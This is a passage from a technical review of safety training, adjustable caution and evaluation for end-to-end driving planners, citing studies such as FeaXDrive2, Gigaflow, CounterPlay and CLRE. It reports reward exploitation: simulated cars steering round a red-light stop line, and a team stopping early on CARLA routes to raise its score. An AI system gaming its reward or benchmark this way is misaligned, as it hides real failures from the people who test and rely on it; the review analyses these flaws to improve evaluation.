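None of these methods stops a correction in one scene from changing the plan in another, because the same network produces both. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FeaXDrive2*, deal with this directly. They ran their imitation-trained planner on NAVSIM's training scenes and sorted the scenes by what happened:

| Category | Scenes | Share of training samples | What the planner learns from |
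|---|---|---|---|
| The old planner collides | 369 | 25% | A safe human trajectory |
| The old planner nearly collides | 1,753 | 15% | A safe human trajectory |
| Safe, but with little room | 8,673 | 25% | The old planner |
| Ordinary and safe | 71,883 | 35% | The old planner |

"Little room" means that the car came within half a metre of something, or that a larger vehicle on the same path would have failed a safety check. In training, a collision scene comes up about 139 times as often as an ordinary one.

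In the dangerous scenes, the planner learns to imitate the human driver, but only if the human trajectory passes every safety check and covers at least half the distance of the old plan. The distance condition keeps training from replacing a plan that collides with one that barely moves. In the safe scenes, the planner learns to match a frozen copy of itself from before this training. Each version generates a plan from random noise in five steps. The program gives both the same noise, because different noise could make their plans differ even if training had changed nothing. It then compares their intermediate steps and final trajectories.

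GRPO also compares the planner with a reference model, but in every scene, including those where the old plan crashes. In *FeaXDrive2*, the reference copy has no influence on the dangerous scenes.

Leng and colleagues then removed most of the comparison with the frozen copy and counted at-fault collisions in the 12,146 test scenes. They report the totals and the number of new collisions, which the old planner had avoided, so the number of collisions eliminated can be calculated.

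| Planner | Collisions | Old collisions removed | New collisions added | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 181 | – | – | 86.99 |
| With the frozen copy | 123 | 61 | 3 | 88.55 |
| With most of the comparison removed | 113 | 94 | 26 | 88.75 |

Comparison with the frozen copy prevented 23 new collisions, but it also left 33 old ones that the planner without most of that comparison avoided. That planner has fewer collisions in total and a higher PDMS, so a developer choosing a planner for a new car might well prefer it. For a fleet already on the road, its 26 new collisions in scenes that used to be safe are a more serious problem, because earlier tests and experience no longer show where the car can be trusted.

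Even the freer version was weakly tied to the copy through a comparison of single generation steps at artificial starting points. Removing the copy entirely might cause more new collisions, but Leng and colleagues didn't test that.

They also don't report how far the freer planner drove, so this comparison gives no evidence that the copy protects progress. They do compare distances for two versions trained with the copy, one of which uses extra camera detail from around the edges of the car. Both averaged about 20.2 metres per scene and ended about 9.6% of scenes at a standstill. This suggests the extra detail didn't slow the car, but it doesn't show whether the safety training changed its speed.

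Training the new planner to match a frozen copy of the old one preserves the old planner's faults as well as its skills. If the old planner waits behind a double-parked van when the oncoming lane is empty, it breaks no rule, so the scene counts as safe and the new planner learns to wait too. Targeted correction can keep new caution out of ordinary driving, but a planner that was already slow after imitation learning needs a different remedy, such as a stage of training for progress.

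*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows that freezing most of the network, instead of copying its behaviour, isn't enough to preserve what it could already do. The researchers updated a driving network called Diffusion Planner on seven groups of recorded scenes in turn, training only small added modules that amounted to 0.61% of its parameters. The original planner had passed 48 of 56 closed-loop tests. After the updates, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed only two that it had failed before. When training also replayed 512 stored examples from each earlier group, it failed one of the 48 and passed two of the others.

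The damage was much smaller when the researchers reversed the order of the groups. These updates were further imitation training, not safety training, so the numbers don't carry over directly to safety training. But a small change to a network can cause a large change in how it drives. Li and colleagues recommend comparing each updated planner with the one in service and counting the tests that only the updated planner fails, since an average can hide these new failures.

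### Recognising the dangerous scenes

All these methods need to identify the dangerous scenes. During training this is fairly easy, because the simulator shows which plans fail. But which scenes are labeled dangerous depends on the planner and on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Khaled M., 2026) generated 50 dangerous scenes for each of two planners, designed to exploit that planner's weaknesses, and paired each scene with a safe way out. Fine-tuning one of the planners, DiffusionDrive, on its own scenes cut its collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2% in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test of dangerous situations. Fine-tuning it on the other planner's scenes cut the rate by only 6.7 points, rather than 18.3. A developer therefore can't expect the same benefit from a standard collection of dangerous scenes. The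 paper reports that normal driving remained largely intact.

A car on the road has no simulator to label the scene. In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a planner that has to make this judgement itself. They froze the original network's weights and used RL to train several small additions, mainly on the hardest 1% of its training scenes. In each new scene, the program measures how much the additions disagree and uses this to choose between the original planner and the specialist one, which includes the additions.

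| Version | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 98.1 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| RL without further imitation | 99.0 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| RL with further imitation | 98.7 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| The same, switching between specialist and old planner | 99.0 | 97.9 | 96.4 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

RL alone made the planner safer but slower, and Liu and colleagues describe the result as overly conservative. Continued imitation more than recovered the lost progress, with slightly more collisions. Switching between the two planners then brought the collision score back to 99.0 and raised EP by another 2.5 points. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the same NC and EP for a version that retrained the whole planning part of the network, so the low progress may not be due only to the missing imitation.)

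Rescued plans can't easily explain all of this gain. At most 6.6% of the old planner's plans scored zero, and at least 2.1% of the final version's did. Even if every rescued plan had made full progress, EP would have risen by only about 4.5 points, but it rose by 5.0. The car probably drove farther in other scenes too. However, the reward was PDMS, which directly credits progress, so the extra progress may have come from the reward rather than from limiting the correction to hard scenes.

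The benefit depended heavily on how well the program estimated its uncertainty. The best version used the old planner in half of the scenes. EP was 84.7 when the old planner handled 2% of scenes and 85.3 when it handled 83%. With a cruder statistical rule for the same decision, EP dropped back to 81.8 and PDMS to 87.9, which is worse than not switching.

The number of hard scenes in training made less difference. Using the hardest 10% instead of 1% lowered EP from 86.8 to 86.1. Waymo's BC-SAC made much less progress when it trained only on the hardest scenes. Liu and colleagues added randomly chosen ordinary scenes to the hard ones, which may be why their planner didn't learn to treat every street as dangerous.

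### The comparison that would settle it

Four explanations for good progress after targeted training remain possible. Limiting the correction may protect ordinary driving, the corrected plans may raise average progress, replacing bad plans on the road may account for most of the progress, or the reward may favor speed. To tell these apart, a developer would start from one planner and train two versions with the same safety objective, no reward for progress and the same number of updates. One version would learn from the safety objective in every scene, while the other would learn from it only in dangerous scenes and follow a frozen copy of the original planner in the rest. The developer would then test all three planners with and without replacement of bad plans.

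The results should give the distance driven in metres, separately for scenes where every version avoids a violation and scenes where the original planner failed. If the targeted version drives farther than the other in the scenes that all versions handle safely, limiting the correction does protect progress. If the two cover the same distance there, any difference in EP comes from plans that failed before they were corrected.

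None of these papers includes that comparison. Liu and colleagues came closest, since they started every version from the same planner and varied both the imitation and the switching, but they reported progress only as an average over all scenes. Leng and colleagues varied the frozen copy and counted new failures, but did not report progress. Someone with the trained networks from either study could fill in most of the comparison just by running new tests and counting the results separately for each group of scenes.

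## Adjusting caution after training

All the training methods described so far leave the planner with one level of caution, stored in its weights. If developers want a more careful car for icy roads, or a bolder one for a street where it keeps holding up buses, they have to retrain the network. To avoid retraining, they can give the network its level of caution as an input, train a separate output layer for each driving style, or use a separate program to correct the network's plans.

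### Giving the reward weights to the planner

Reward conditioning turns the weights of the reward into an input to the network. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it in Gigaflow, a simulator where copies of one network drive every vehicle and learn from each other without any human recordings. The reward adds up terms for reaching the destination, collisions, lane position, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration:

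reward = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ.

Normally the developer fixes the weights w before training. In Gigaflow, each vehicle gets its own random weights, and the network receives them together with the positions and speeds of nearby traffic. Training maximises the expected reward averaged over all these weights, so the network has to learn the best way to drive for each combination. After training, the developer can change the car's driving style by choosing different weights, without retraining.

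In the toy example with three behaviours, a conditioned network could learn all three in one run, and the developer could pick one after seeing the results. But the driving may not change gradually as the penalty rises. In this example, raising the penalty from 2 to 2.5 changes nothing, while raising it from 2.8 to 3 switches the planner from assertive to cautious driving.

The random weights also make the simulated traffic more varied. Some vehicles drive timidly, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the flow of traffic. The network receives only the weights of the vehicle it is driving, so it has to learn to cope with nearby vehicles without being given theirs.

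The largest run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took just under ten days on eight GPUs. CaRL's longest run took a week on eight GPUs for a single set of weights, so training a range of styles can take only a few days longer than training one.

For a long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose weights that prioritised safety. The vehicles drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. This comparison favours the planner because every other vehicle was a copy of it, also with safety-first weights. The test also used less random disturbance and more frequent decisions than training, so the result can't be attributed to the weights alone.

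Gigaflow's network receives exact positions instead of camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network with random weights and used it to teach a camera-based planner. That planner scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop test with realistic images, compared with 35.7 for the same planner design trained on human trajectories. But if the teacher demonstrates only one setting, the planner learns only that level of caution, and it can't be adjusted afterward by changing the setting.

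Conditioning may also make the planner worse at its basic task. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a self-play network without conditioning had a goal score of 99.29% on Waymo's recorded scenes. Adding three reward weights to its input, in the style of Gigaflow, lowered the score to 94.70%. An extra input doesn't always lower the score, since the paper's own network, which receives a different signal in a different way, scored 99.41%. The reward-conditioned network may have needed more training to learn many objectives at once.

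### What a replication in Tartu confirmed

Sisask followed Gigaflow's approach at the University of Tartu, using a detailed map of the city. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is

C × (1 + 0.1·v),

where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. A waypoint earns 0.25 points, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. At 10 metres per second, a collision therefore costs as much as eight waypoints, or 40 seconds of driving, if C is 1, and only about four seconds if C is 0.1. If C is at least 0.5, the collision also ends the drive, so the vehicle loses all its later rewards.

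The weights did change how the vehicles drove. Vehicles with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty weight above 0.25 made no further difference.

In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two vehicles had a C below 0.1, although only about 19% of all pairs include such a vehicle. Those pairs were therefore roughly four times as likely to collide as the others. The other vehicle's C made little difference, which suggests that a careful setting gives limited protection against a reckless driver.

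### Where the replication failed

For the driving tests, Sisask set all the penalties to their highest training values. The two Tartu networks still had driving scores of only 29 and 30 on CARLA's leaderboard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the better Tartu network collided in 2.20% of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%. The Tartu networks are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow, so scale may explain much of the gap.

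Some failures, however, came from the reward. It penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask inspected, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven round it. The weight for red lights was already at its maximum, and raising it further would only have increased the incentive to drive round the line.

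The reward also had no term for letting pedestrians cross. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of the test scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15%. Adjusting the existing weights can't address this directly, because it only strengthens or weakens incentives already in the reward.

In another failure, similar to the scene with the double-parked van, the car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. The car and the oncoming vehicle both braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, that self-play can produce driving conventions that work among copies of the network but not with people. The usual remedies are elaborate rewards and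 randomised simulations, which they call brittle and labour-intensive. They add a small amount of human driving data instead.

### What a bolder setting gains and costs

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a network with ten adjustable weights and compared three settings in 1,000 difficult scenes. The aggressive setting reached its goal most often and collided most often. The cautious setting reached its goal least often, yet collided slightly more often than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues think hesitating in dense traffic provoked some of the cautious setting's collisions, though they didn't test this separately.

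*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off more closely, using a network trained the same way. The network drove the same 1,000 scenes with each of eight kinds of surrounding traffic, for 8,000 runs in all. A run scores zero unless the car reaches its goal in time, stays on the road and causes no collision. A successful run earns up to 100 points for comfort and lane position. The overall score therefore depends mainly on how often runs succeed.

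At the normal setting, 23.1% of runs ended because the car ran out of time and 3.8% ended in a collision it caused, so hesitation was about six times as common a failure as causing a crash.

Wei and colleagues then trained the network further in two ways. One was more self-play. The other used the dial to look for better decisions:

1. The program takes a failed run and goes back to an earlier moment, which it chooses with the network's own estimates of how well the drive was going.
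2. It restarts from there with five settings, from cautious to aggressive.
3. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and causes no new or earlier accident for anyone else.
4. It repeats the successful retry with new random choices, to check that it wasn't luck.
5. It trains the network to drive that way at the normal setting.

The table gives the score and, after the slash, the percentage of runs with an at-fault collision.

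| Setting | Original network | More self-play | Training on successful retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 / 3.75% | 58.7 / 2.17% | 66.6 / 2.57% |
| Halfway | 64.2 / 4.03% | 64.7 / 2.75% | 73.6 / 1.79% |
| Aggressive | 69.9 / 4.38% | 69.5 / 3.12% | 73.6 / 1.92% |

In the original network, turning the dial from normal to aggressive raises the score by 11 points and adds about six collisions per 1,000 runs, as one would expect. The increase in collisions, from roughly 300 to 350 over all the runs, is probably real but could be due to chance.

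At the normal setting, training on retries raised the score by 8 points and cut the collision rate by almost a third. Adjusting the dial could not improve both together. The extra training used only 1% as much simulated experience as the original training. It turned 45.9% of the runs that had timed out into successes, compared with 4.9% for more self-play, but the retrained network failed about 5% of the runs that the original had completed.

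In the retrained network, the halfway setting is also better than the normal one on both measures. Its collision rate is 0.78 percentage points lower, a difference well beyond the typical variation between the three training runs. A developer who chose the normal setting because it sounded safer would get a planner below the safety-progress frontier.

The retries worked best when they included bold driving as well as cautious driving. With cautious retries alone, the network reached its goal in 66.5% of runs and caused collisions in 2.88%. With all five settings, the figures were 79.0% and 2.57%. Avoiding some of the failures evidently required an earlier, more decisive move.

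### Separate output layers for separate styles

A simpler way to offer several styles is to train one network with several output layers. In *Drive As You Like* (2025, revised in 2026), Fan, Luo and colleagues first trained a planner on human driving, then made four copies of its last layer. They kept one as the base and used GRPO to train the others to be aggressive, conservative or comfortable. The rest of the network stayed frozen, so training one style couldn't damage another. A language model picks the style from the passenger's request, such as the aggressive one for someone late for work.

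The rewards for these styles depend on speed, acceleration, jerk and the distance to the vehicle in front, and include no separate term for collisions.

| Style | Average speed | Average jerk | Collisions in 2,000 scenes | nuPlan score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 9.57 m/s | 2.58 m/s³ | 18 | 78.7 |
| Base | 10.59 m/s | 2.66 m/s³ | 17 | 81.7 |
| Comfortable | 11.03 m/s | 1.85 m/s³ | 22 | 83.3 |
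| Aggressive | 12.50 m/s | 2.43 m/s³ | 24 | 75.1 |

The conservative style was 10% slower than the base with no visible gain in safety, as it had one more collision. All three trained styles collided more often than the base, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The base had only 17 collisions, so this test could also have missed a real one-third reduction in collisions.

The comfortable style cut jerk by 30% and was slightly faster than the base, which is evidence against treating comfort and speed as opposites.

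Fan and colleagues also compared two rewards for the conservative style. One directly rewarded low speed and gentle acceleration. The other combined these aims with safety, smoothness and efficiency.

| Reward | Training epochs | Change in average speed | nuPlan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | – | 93.3 |
| Direct | 3 | −7% | 91.4 |
| Direct | 20 | −19% | 62.1 |
| Mixed | 3 | −1% | 92.7 |
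| Mixed | 20 | −2% | 78.6 |

After the same number of epochs, the stronger pressure cost more planning quality. But slower driving can explain only a small part of the loss. Progress has 5/16 of the weight in nuPlan's average, so covering 19% less distance should cost about 6 points, and the score fell by 31. The rest must come from violations, poor comfort or scenes where the car hardly moved. (The speeds and scores come from different sets of scenes, so this calculation is rough.)

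The mixed reward worked less well than the direct reward for slowing the car, even though it looks gentler. Twenty epochs of training on the mixed reward lowered the total score by 15 points and slowed the car by 2%, whereas three epochs on the direct reward lowered the score by 2 points and slowed the car by 7%. Much of the lost score seems to come from training for too long on a reward that leaves out important parts of driving. Developers should therefore check the total score every few epochs and stop training as soon as the driving style is distinct enough.

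These results, the cautious setting that collided more than the normal one, and Waymo's test planner that slowed inside an intersection all indicate that a slower driving style is not automatically safer. "Cautious" is only a label for a set of weights, so the developer has to measure that setting's collisions separately.

### Correcting plans while the car drives

A layer outside the network can change the car's behaviour without changing the network at all. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, describe such a layer, CLRE. It works on each new plan as follows:

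1. The frozen planner supplies a three-second trajectory and its predictions of where other road users will go.
2. An optimiser adjusts the trajectory from at least eight starting points, such as braking, speeding up or moving sideways. Each result has a cost, which rises if the car departs from the plan, gets close to a road user or the road edge, drives much faster than planned or moves jerkily. The cost falls as the car gets farther along its route.
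3. A separate check discards every candidate that comes within 5 centimetres of a road user's predicted position.
4. The car follows the cheapest remaining candidate. If there is none, it follows the centre of its route at its current speed until one appears.
5. A forward radar limits the speed so that the car can stop in time, and triggers full braking in an emergency.

The radar limit uses the same stopping-distance formula as the calculation of maximum speed from visibility. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, braking at 4 m/s² and 2 metres to spare, a car approaching an obstacle 20 metres ahead may drive at up to 38 km/h. The radar limit doesn't rely on the planner's predictions, so it still works when they are wrong.

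CLRE can also get a stalled car moving. If the planner's trajectory hardly advances, the layer reduces the penalty for departing from that trajectory, and the reward for progress outweighs it. On one route, the planner VAD produced a plan of zero length and the car never left the starting point, but with CLRE it completed the route.

Without any training, CLRE raised VAD's average route completion from 55.7% to 71.5% over Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Collisions fell from 117 to 97, and because the car also drove farther, the rate fell from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. This is still far from acceptable driving, even allowing for the test's deliberately difficult situations, and VAD left more room for improvement than a good planner would.

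Hu and colleagues removed parts of the layer on the first 36 routes to see what each contributed:

| Version | Completed routes | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLRE | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| No reward for progress | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| No check for predicted collisions | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| No radar limit or gentler braking | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |

The reward for progress led to seven more completed routes and eight more collisions. More than one extra collision per extra completed route would be unacceptable in a real car. But Hu and colleagues warn against treating the 2 collisions without the reward as a sign of safety, because a stalled car may never reach the danger. Measuring collisions per distance driven doesn't solve this, because a car that stalls before the danger has driven only the easy part of the route.

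The collision check and the radar layer avoid this trade-off. Removing the check added seven collisions and barely changed the distance driven. Removing the radar layer added six collisions and made the ride rougher, while the number of completed routes stayed the same. Some run-time safeguards therefore barely reduce progress, because they intervene only when a plan looks dangerous.

The effect also depends on the planner. With the same settings that got VAD moving, CLRE cut collisions for DriveTransformer, a bolder planner, from 20 to 5 on 11 routes, but average route completion fell from 85.4% to 71.1%. Eleven routes are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that one set of weights won't suit every planner.

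CLRE's main weakness is that its collision check relies on the planner's predictions. It uses only the most likely movement of each road user. When Hu and colleagues required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable candidate rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. This is the freezing-robot problem again, since the car has fewer ways forward when it must allow for more possible movements by others.

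The layer is also too slow at present for use on real streets. The simulator needs a command every 50 milliseconds, but VAD alone takes 132 milliseconds and CLRE adds another 100, so the simulation pauses until they finish.

### Choosing among existing plans

Other run-time layers choose among ready-made plans instead of changing one. Distelzweig and colleagues combined the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with a bolder planner trained by self-play. PDM-Closed drives while at least one of its 15 proposals is acceptable. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the program simulates the bolder planner's best options for one second and picks one.

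On nuPlan's standard scenes with reacting traffic, this raised the collision score from 97.9 to 98.4 and progress from 90.3 to 91.1 compared with PDM-Closed alone, but comfort fell from 94.7 to 92.0. The gains are small because PDM-Closed already does well in ordinary traffic. In the 1,000 difficult scenes, where traffic follows simple rules, the total score rose from 24.0 to 48.5. The bolder planner alone scored 46.7 there, so most of that gain came from its more assertive driving.

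*AXE* filters its fixed list of 8,192 trajectories. A trajectory fails if a corner of the car would leave the area the network classifies as drivable, or if the car would overlap a detected object within the first second. The filter doubles the length and width of pedestrians and cyclists to leave more room around them. It then places all failed trajectories below the others and passes the top 256 to a more detailed ranking.

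At 10 metres per second, the one-second collision check covers only the first 10 metres, but a car needs 17.5 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². Beyond the first 10 metres, the planner relies on the network's own collision scores.

*AXE* also lists several dangers that can get past the filter. The filter uses the network's own front view, so it can't account for objects the network has missed or vehicles approaching from behind. The planner learned nothing about the state of traffic lights and may drive through a red one. If fewer than 256 trajectories pass, the best of the failed ones fill the remaining places. This keeps the planner from running out of options, but the filter then only lowers the chance of a dangerous plan and doesn't rule it out.

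### Retraining, conditioning or run-time correction

| | Retraining | Reward conditioning | Run-time correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new setting | Another training run | Almost none, after one long run | No training, but more computing for every plan |
| Going back | Reload the old network | Restore the old weights | Switch the layer off |
| Typical failure | New mistakes in scenes the old planner handled | No control over anything the reward leaves out | Wrong predictions, missed objects or no acceptable plan |

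Using a separate output layer for each driving style is a middle option between retraining and conditioning. Each new style needs a short training run, but the car can switch immediately between trained styles.

Distelzweig and colleagues point out that conditioning shifts the developer's effort from designing one reward to choosing the range of weights for training. If the range is too narrow, the developer may later need a setting outside it, which the network hasn't learned to drive with.

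A dial or a run-time layer suits changes that must be quick or temporary, such as slowing a fleet in heavy rain. Neither is a good permanent fix for a planner that waits behind a parked van when the road is clear. Turning up its boldness might get it past the van, but would also make it bolder near pedestrians. Training on the scenes where the planner hesitates can correct the fault itself, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a dial helps to find the right correction.

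Who can change the settings also matters. A passenger could reasonably choose a smoother ride, but Gigaflow's weights also determine how likely the car is to run a red light. A developer should offer only settings that have each passed the full set of safety tests, because good results at one setting don't guarantee good results at another.

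## Checking that the planner is safer and not just driving less

After safety training, a planner usually commits fewer violations in the next test. It may have become better at avoiding them, but it may also have driven less, or the test may have missed new violations. The checks below are best run in order, because the first three need only test logs the developer already has.

| Check | Error it catches |
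|---|---|
| Divide violations by distance and progress | The car had fewer violations because it drove less |
| Recalculate the score as if the car had stopped earlier | The score rewards giving up |
| Count every collision, whoever caused it | Other vehicles now hit the car from behind |
| Include scenes where going is right and scenes where waiting is right | The planner always stops, or never does |
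| Change the surrounding traffic | The planner is safe only among drivers it knows |
| Repeat the training and the test | The improvement was chance |

### Correcting for distance

A low violation count is poor evidence of safety if the car hardly drives. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report an extreme case in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, using a simulated racetrack with 200 barriers. The car had 40 seconds to get through seven stages and received one penalty point for every time step in contact with a barrier or wall. Some of the training methods also used feedback from a network that compares images with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. In 1,000 test drives, no car completed a stage.

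The last two columns of this table divide their average cost by distance and by progress towards the next goal, both in the simulator's own units:

| Training | Cost per drive | Distance | Progress | Cost / distance | Cost / progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on cost | 342.0 | 5.69 | 2.29 | 60 | 149 |
| Limit | 85.8 | 3.47 | 1.05 | 25 | 82 |
| Limit and image feedback | 21.6 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 11 | 38 |
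| Limit and weighted image feedback | 15.7 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 7 | 40 |

The last method's cost is 22 times lower than the first's per drive, but less than four times lower per unit of progress. The last method also looks clearly safer than the third per unit of distance, but not per unit of progress, because its cars drove farther without getting closer to the goal. Developers should therefore measure safety per unit of distance along the route, not total distance, which also counts driving in circles.

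Tetteh and Fleming concluded that the lower cost largely reflected less movement, and they declined to call any of the methods safer. But movement doesn't explain the whole difference, because four of their six methods covered similar distances, yet their costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

Their results in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, show a less obvious case. In its hardest setting, image feedback cut the share of drives with a very high cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the share with no cost and hardly any reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, which suggests that the car often did very little. Without those drives, the share with a very high cost falls from 33.3% to 27.2%, an improvement of 6 points rather than 12.

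A car that stops before reaching a hazard drives only the easy kilometres, so the developer should also count the scenes in which it covers less than a set share of the human driver's distance. nuPlan sets this threshold at 20%.

### When stopping early raises the score

In the older versions of CARLA's driving score, each collision with a vehicle multiplied the points for the completed distance by 0.60, a value that *TransFuser* (2022) lists. Suppose a planner has five such collisions per route on average, spread randomly along it. After a fraction x of the route it has had 5x on average, and each takes away 40% of the remaining score. The expected score is then

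100 · x · exp(−0.4 · 5x) = 100 · x · exp(−2x).

| Share of the route driven | Expected score, old formula | Expected score, new formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| 75% | 16.7 | 24.4 |
| 100% | 13.5 | 25.7 |

Under the old formula, the planner scores highest by stopping halfway. With n collisions per route, the best stopping point is 2.5/n of the way along, so stopping early raises the score of any planner that averages more than 2.5 collisions per route. That many collisions are unlikely on Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes but common on ten-kilometre routes.

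Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) reported this flaw in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* after exploiting it in a CARLA competition. They calculated that their planner should stop after about 1.2 kilometres of a 10-kilometre route. On a public set of long routes, stopping early cut the share of the route completed from 68.5% to 11.5% and raised the score from 0.96 to 5.10. No good entry on the competition's leaderboard had completed more than 18.1% of the route, so they inferred that all of them stopped early in some way. They proposed a normalised score that penalises infractions per kilometre instead of total infractions. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this score for long routes.

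The operators of CARLA's public leaderboard acknowledged the problem and changed the formula in version 2.1, from March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is now

1 / (1 + 0.7 · vehicle collisions + 1.0 · pedestrian collisions + …).

Each further collision now lowers the score by less than the one before, and the table's last column shows that finishing the route gives the best expected score. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

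Even with the change, a car can still score higher by stopping than by finishing the route. A car that stops after driving 80% of the route without an infraction gets 80 points, while one that finishes but hits one vehicle gets 100/1.7, or 59. Stopping is right if the car can't continue without a collision, but it gets the same 80 points if there was a safe way past.

### Scenes where waiting is right

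In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested this by placing two parked cars on opposite sides of a CARLA road and narrowing the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to nothing. The test car is 1.84 metres wide. They counted gaps of at least 2.30 metres as passable and the four narrowest as blocked, and ran each width three times.

| Planner | Stopped at a blocked gap, of 12 runs | Average driving score there |
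|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 |
| TF++ | 12 | 40.6 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 |
| PDM-Lite (written rules) | 12 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and still got the highest score of any planner in the test. BridgeDrive, which never stopped either, pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres.

Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, decision accuracy. It averages the share of passable cases in which the car gets through without contact and the share of blocked cases in which it stops. A planner that always stops scores 50%, and one that always goes scores at most 50%, so neither can score well. Over this test and two series of left turns across oncoming traffic, PDM-Lite scored 74%, TFv6 60% and BridgeDrive 26%. Whether a case is labelled passable or blocked depends on the chosen safety margins, but the top two and bottom two planners kept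 their places under other reasonable margins.

The separate results are more useful to a developer than the average. TFv6 stopped at every blocked gap, but also at 8 of 24 passable ones. In another series, with a vending machine and two bins at the roadside, it did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stood in its lane. When it had to turn left across traffic, it waited in only 6 of 29 cases where the gap between oncoming cars was too short. The planner therefore needed more caution in traffic, but making it more cautious everywhere would have made it stop needlessly even more often around stationary objects.

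The double-parked van scenario should be tested the same way. A developer can vary the gap in oncoming traffic from a fraction of a second to an empty road and record the smallest gap at which the planner passes the van. If safety training raises that gap from two seconds to four, and three would have been enough, part of the added caution is unnecessary.

### Who hit whom

BehaviorBench (Distelzweig et al., May 2026) counts only at-fault collisions, as NAVSIM does. Under its rules, a car standing still is never at fault, and a car hit from behind is at fault only if it was changing lanes. A planner that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind therefore isn't penalized for the collision. Safety training can make such braking more common, as it may have done in Waymo's experiment with an added safety reward.

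Non-reactive tests can exaggerate this danger. Suppose the car and a follower both drive at 10 metres per second, 10 metres apart, and the car slows gently at 2 m/s². A replayed follower keeps its speed and hits the car after 3.2 seconds. A real driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² would lose only 4.5 metres of the gap and avoid a collision. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard would need a gap of 15 metres to avoid hitting it. The replay shows a collision in both cases, but the real driver would hit the car only in the second.

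The same tests can also miss real rear-end risks. Because so many replayed rear-end collisions are artificial, the at-fault rule removes them all, including those that a real driver could not have avoided. Short scenes may also end before a collision happens. If the follower is 20 metres behind, a normal two-second gap at that speed, gentle braking leads to contact after about 4.5 seconds, but a NAVSIM scene lasts only four.

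Reactive traffic solves the first problem but can make the second worse. The usual rule-based drivers respond instantly to the car ahead, so they may avoid a collision that a person would not. It is best to count every collision, list the rear-end ones separately, and repeat the stopping calculation for each with a human reaction time. Hard braking with a vehicle close behind should also be counted separately, even when it causes no collision.

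### Unfamiliar traffic

BehaviorBench lets a developer keep the planner and the scenes the same and change the drivers around it. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a planner that had trained only among copies of itself, with a simple reward for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road. These are its results in 1,000 difficult scenes:

| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Reached the goal |
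|---|---|---|
| Copies of the planner | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Another self-play network, aggressive setting | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Rule-based drivers | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Network that imitates recorded traffic | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Another self-play network, cautious setting | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The planner collided eight times as often among rule-based drivers as among its own copies. Its collision rate among rule-based drivers did not steadily improve over 100 billion simulated steps of training. The 21.2% collision rate is partly artificial, but that can't explain why the planner also collided far more often among the three reactive models.

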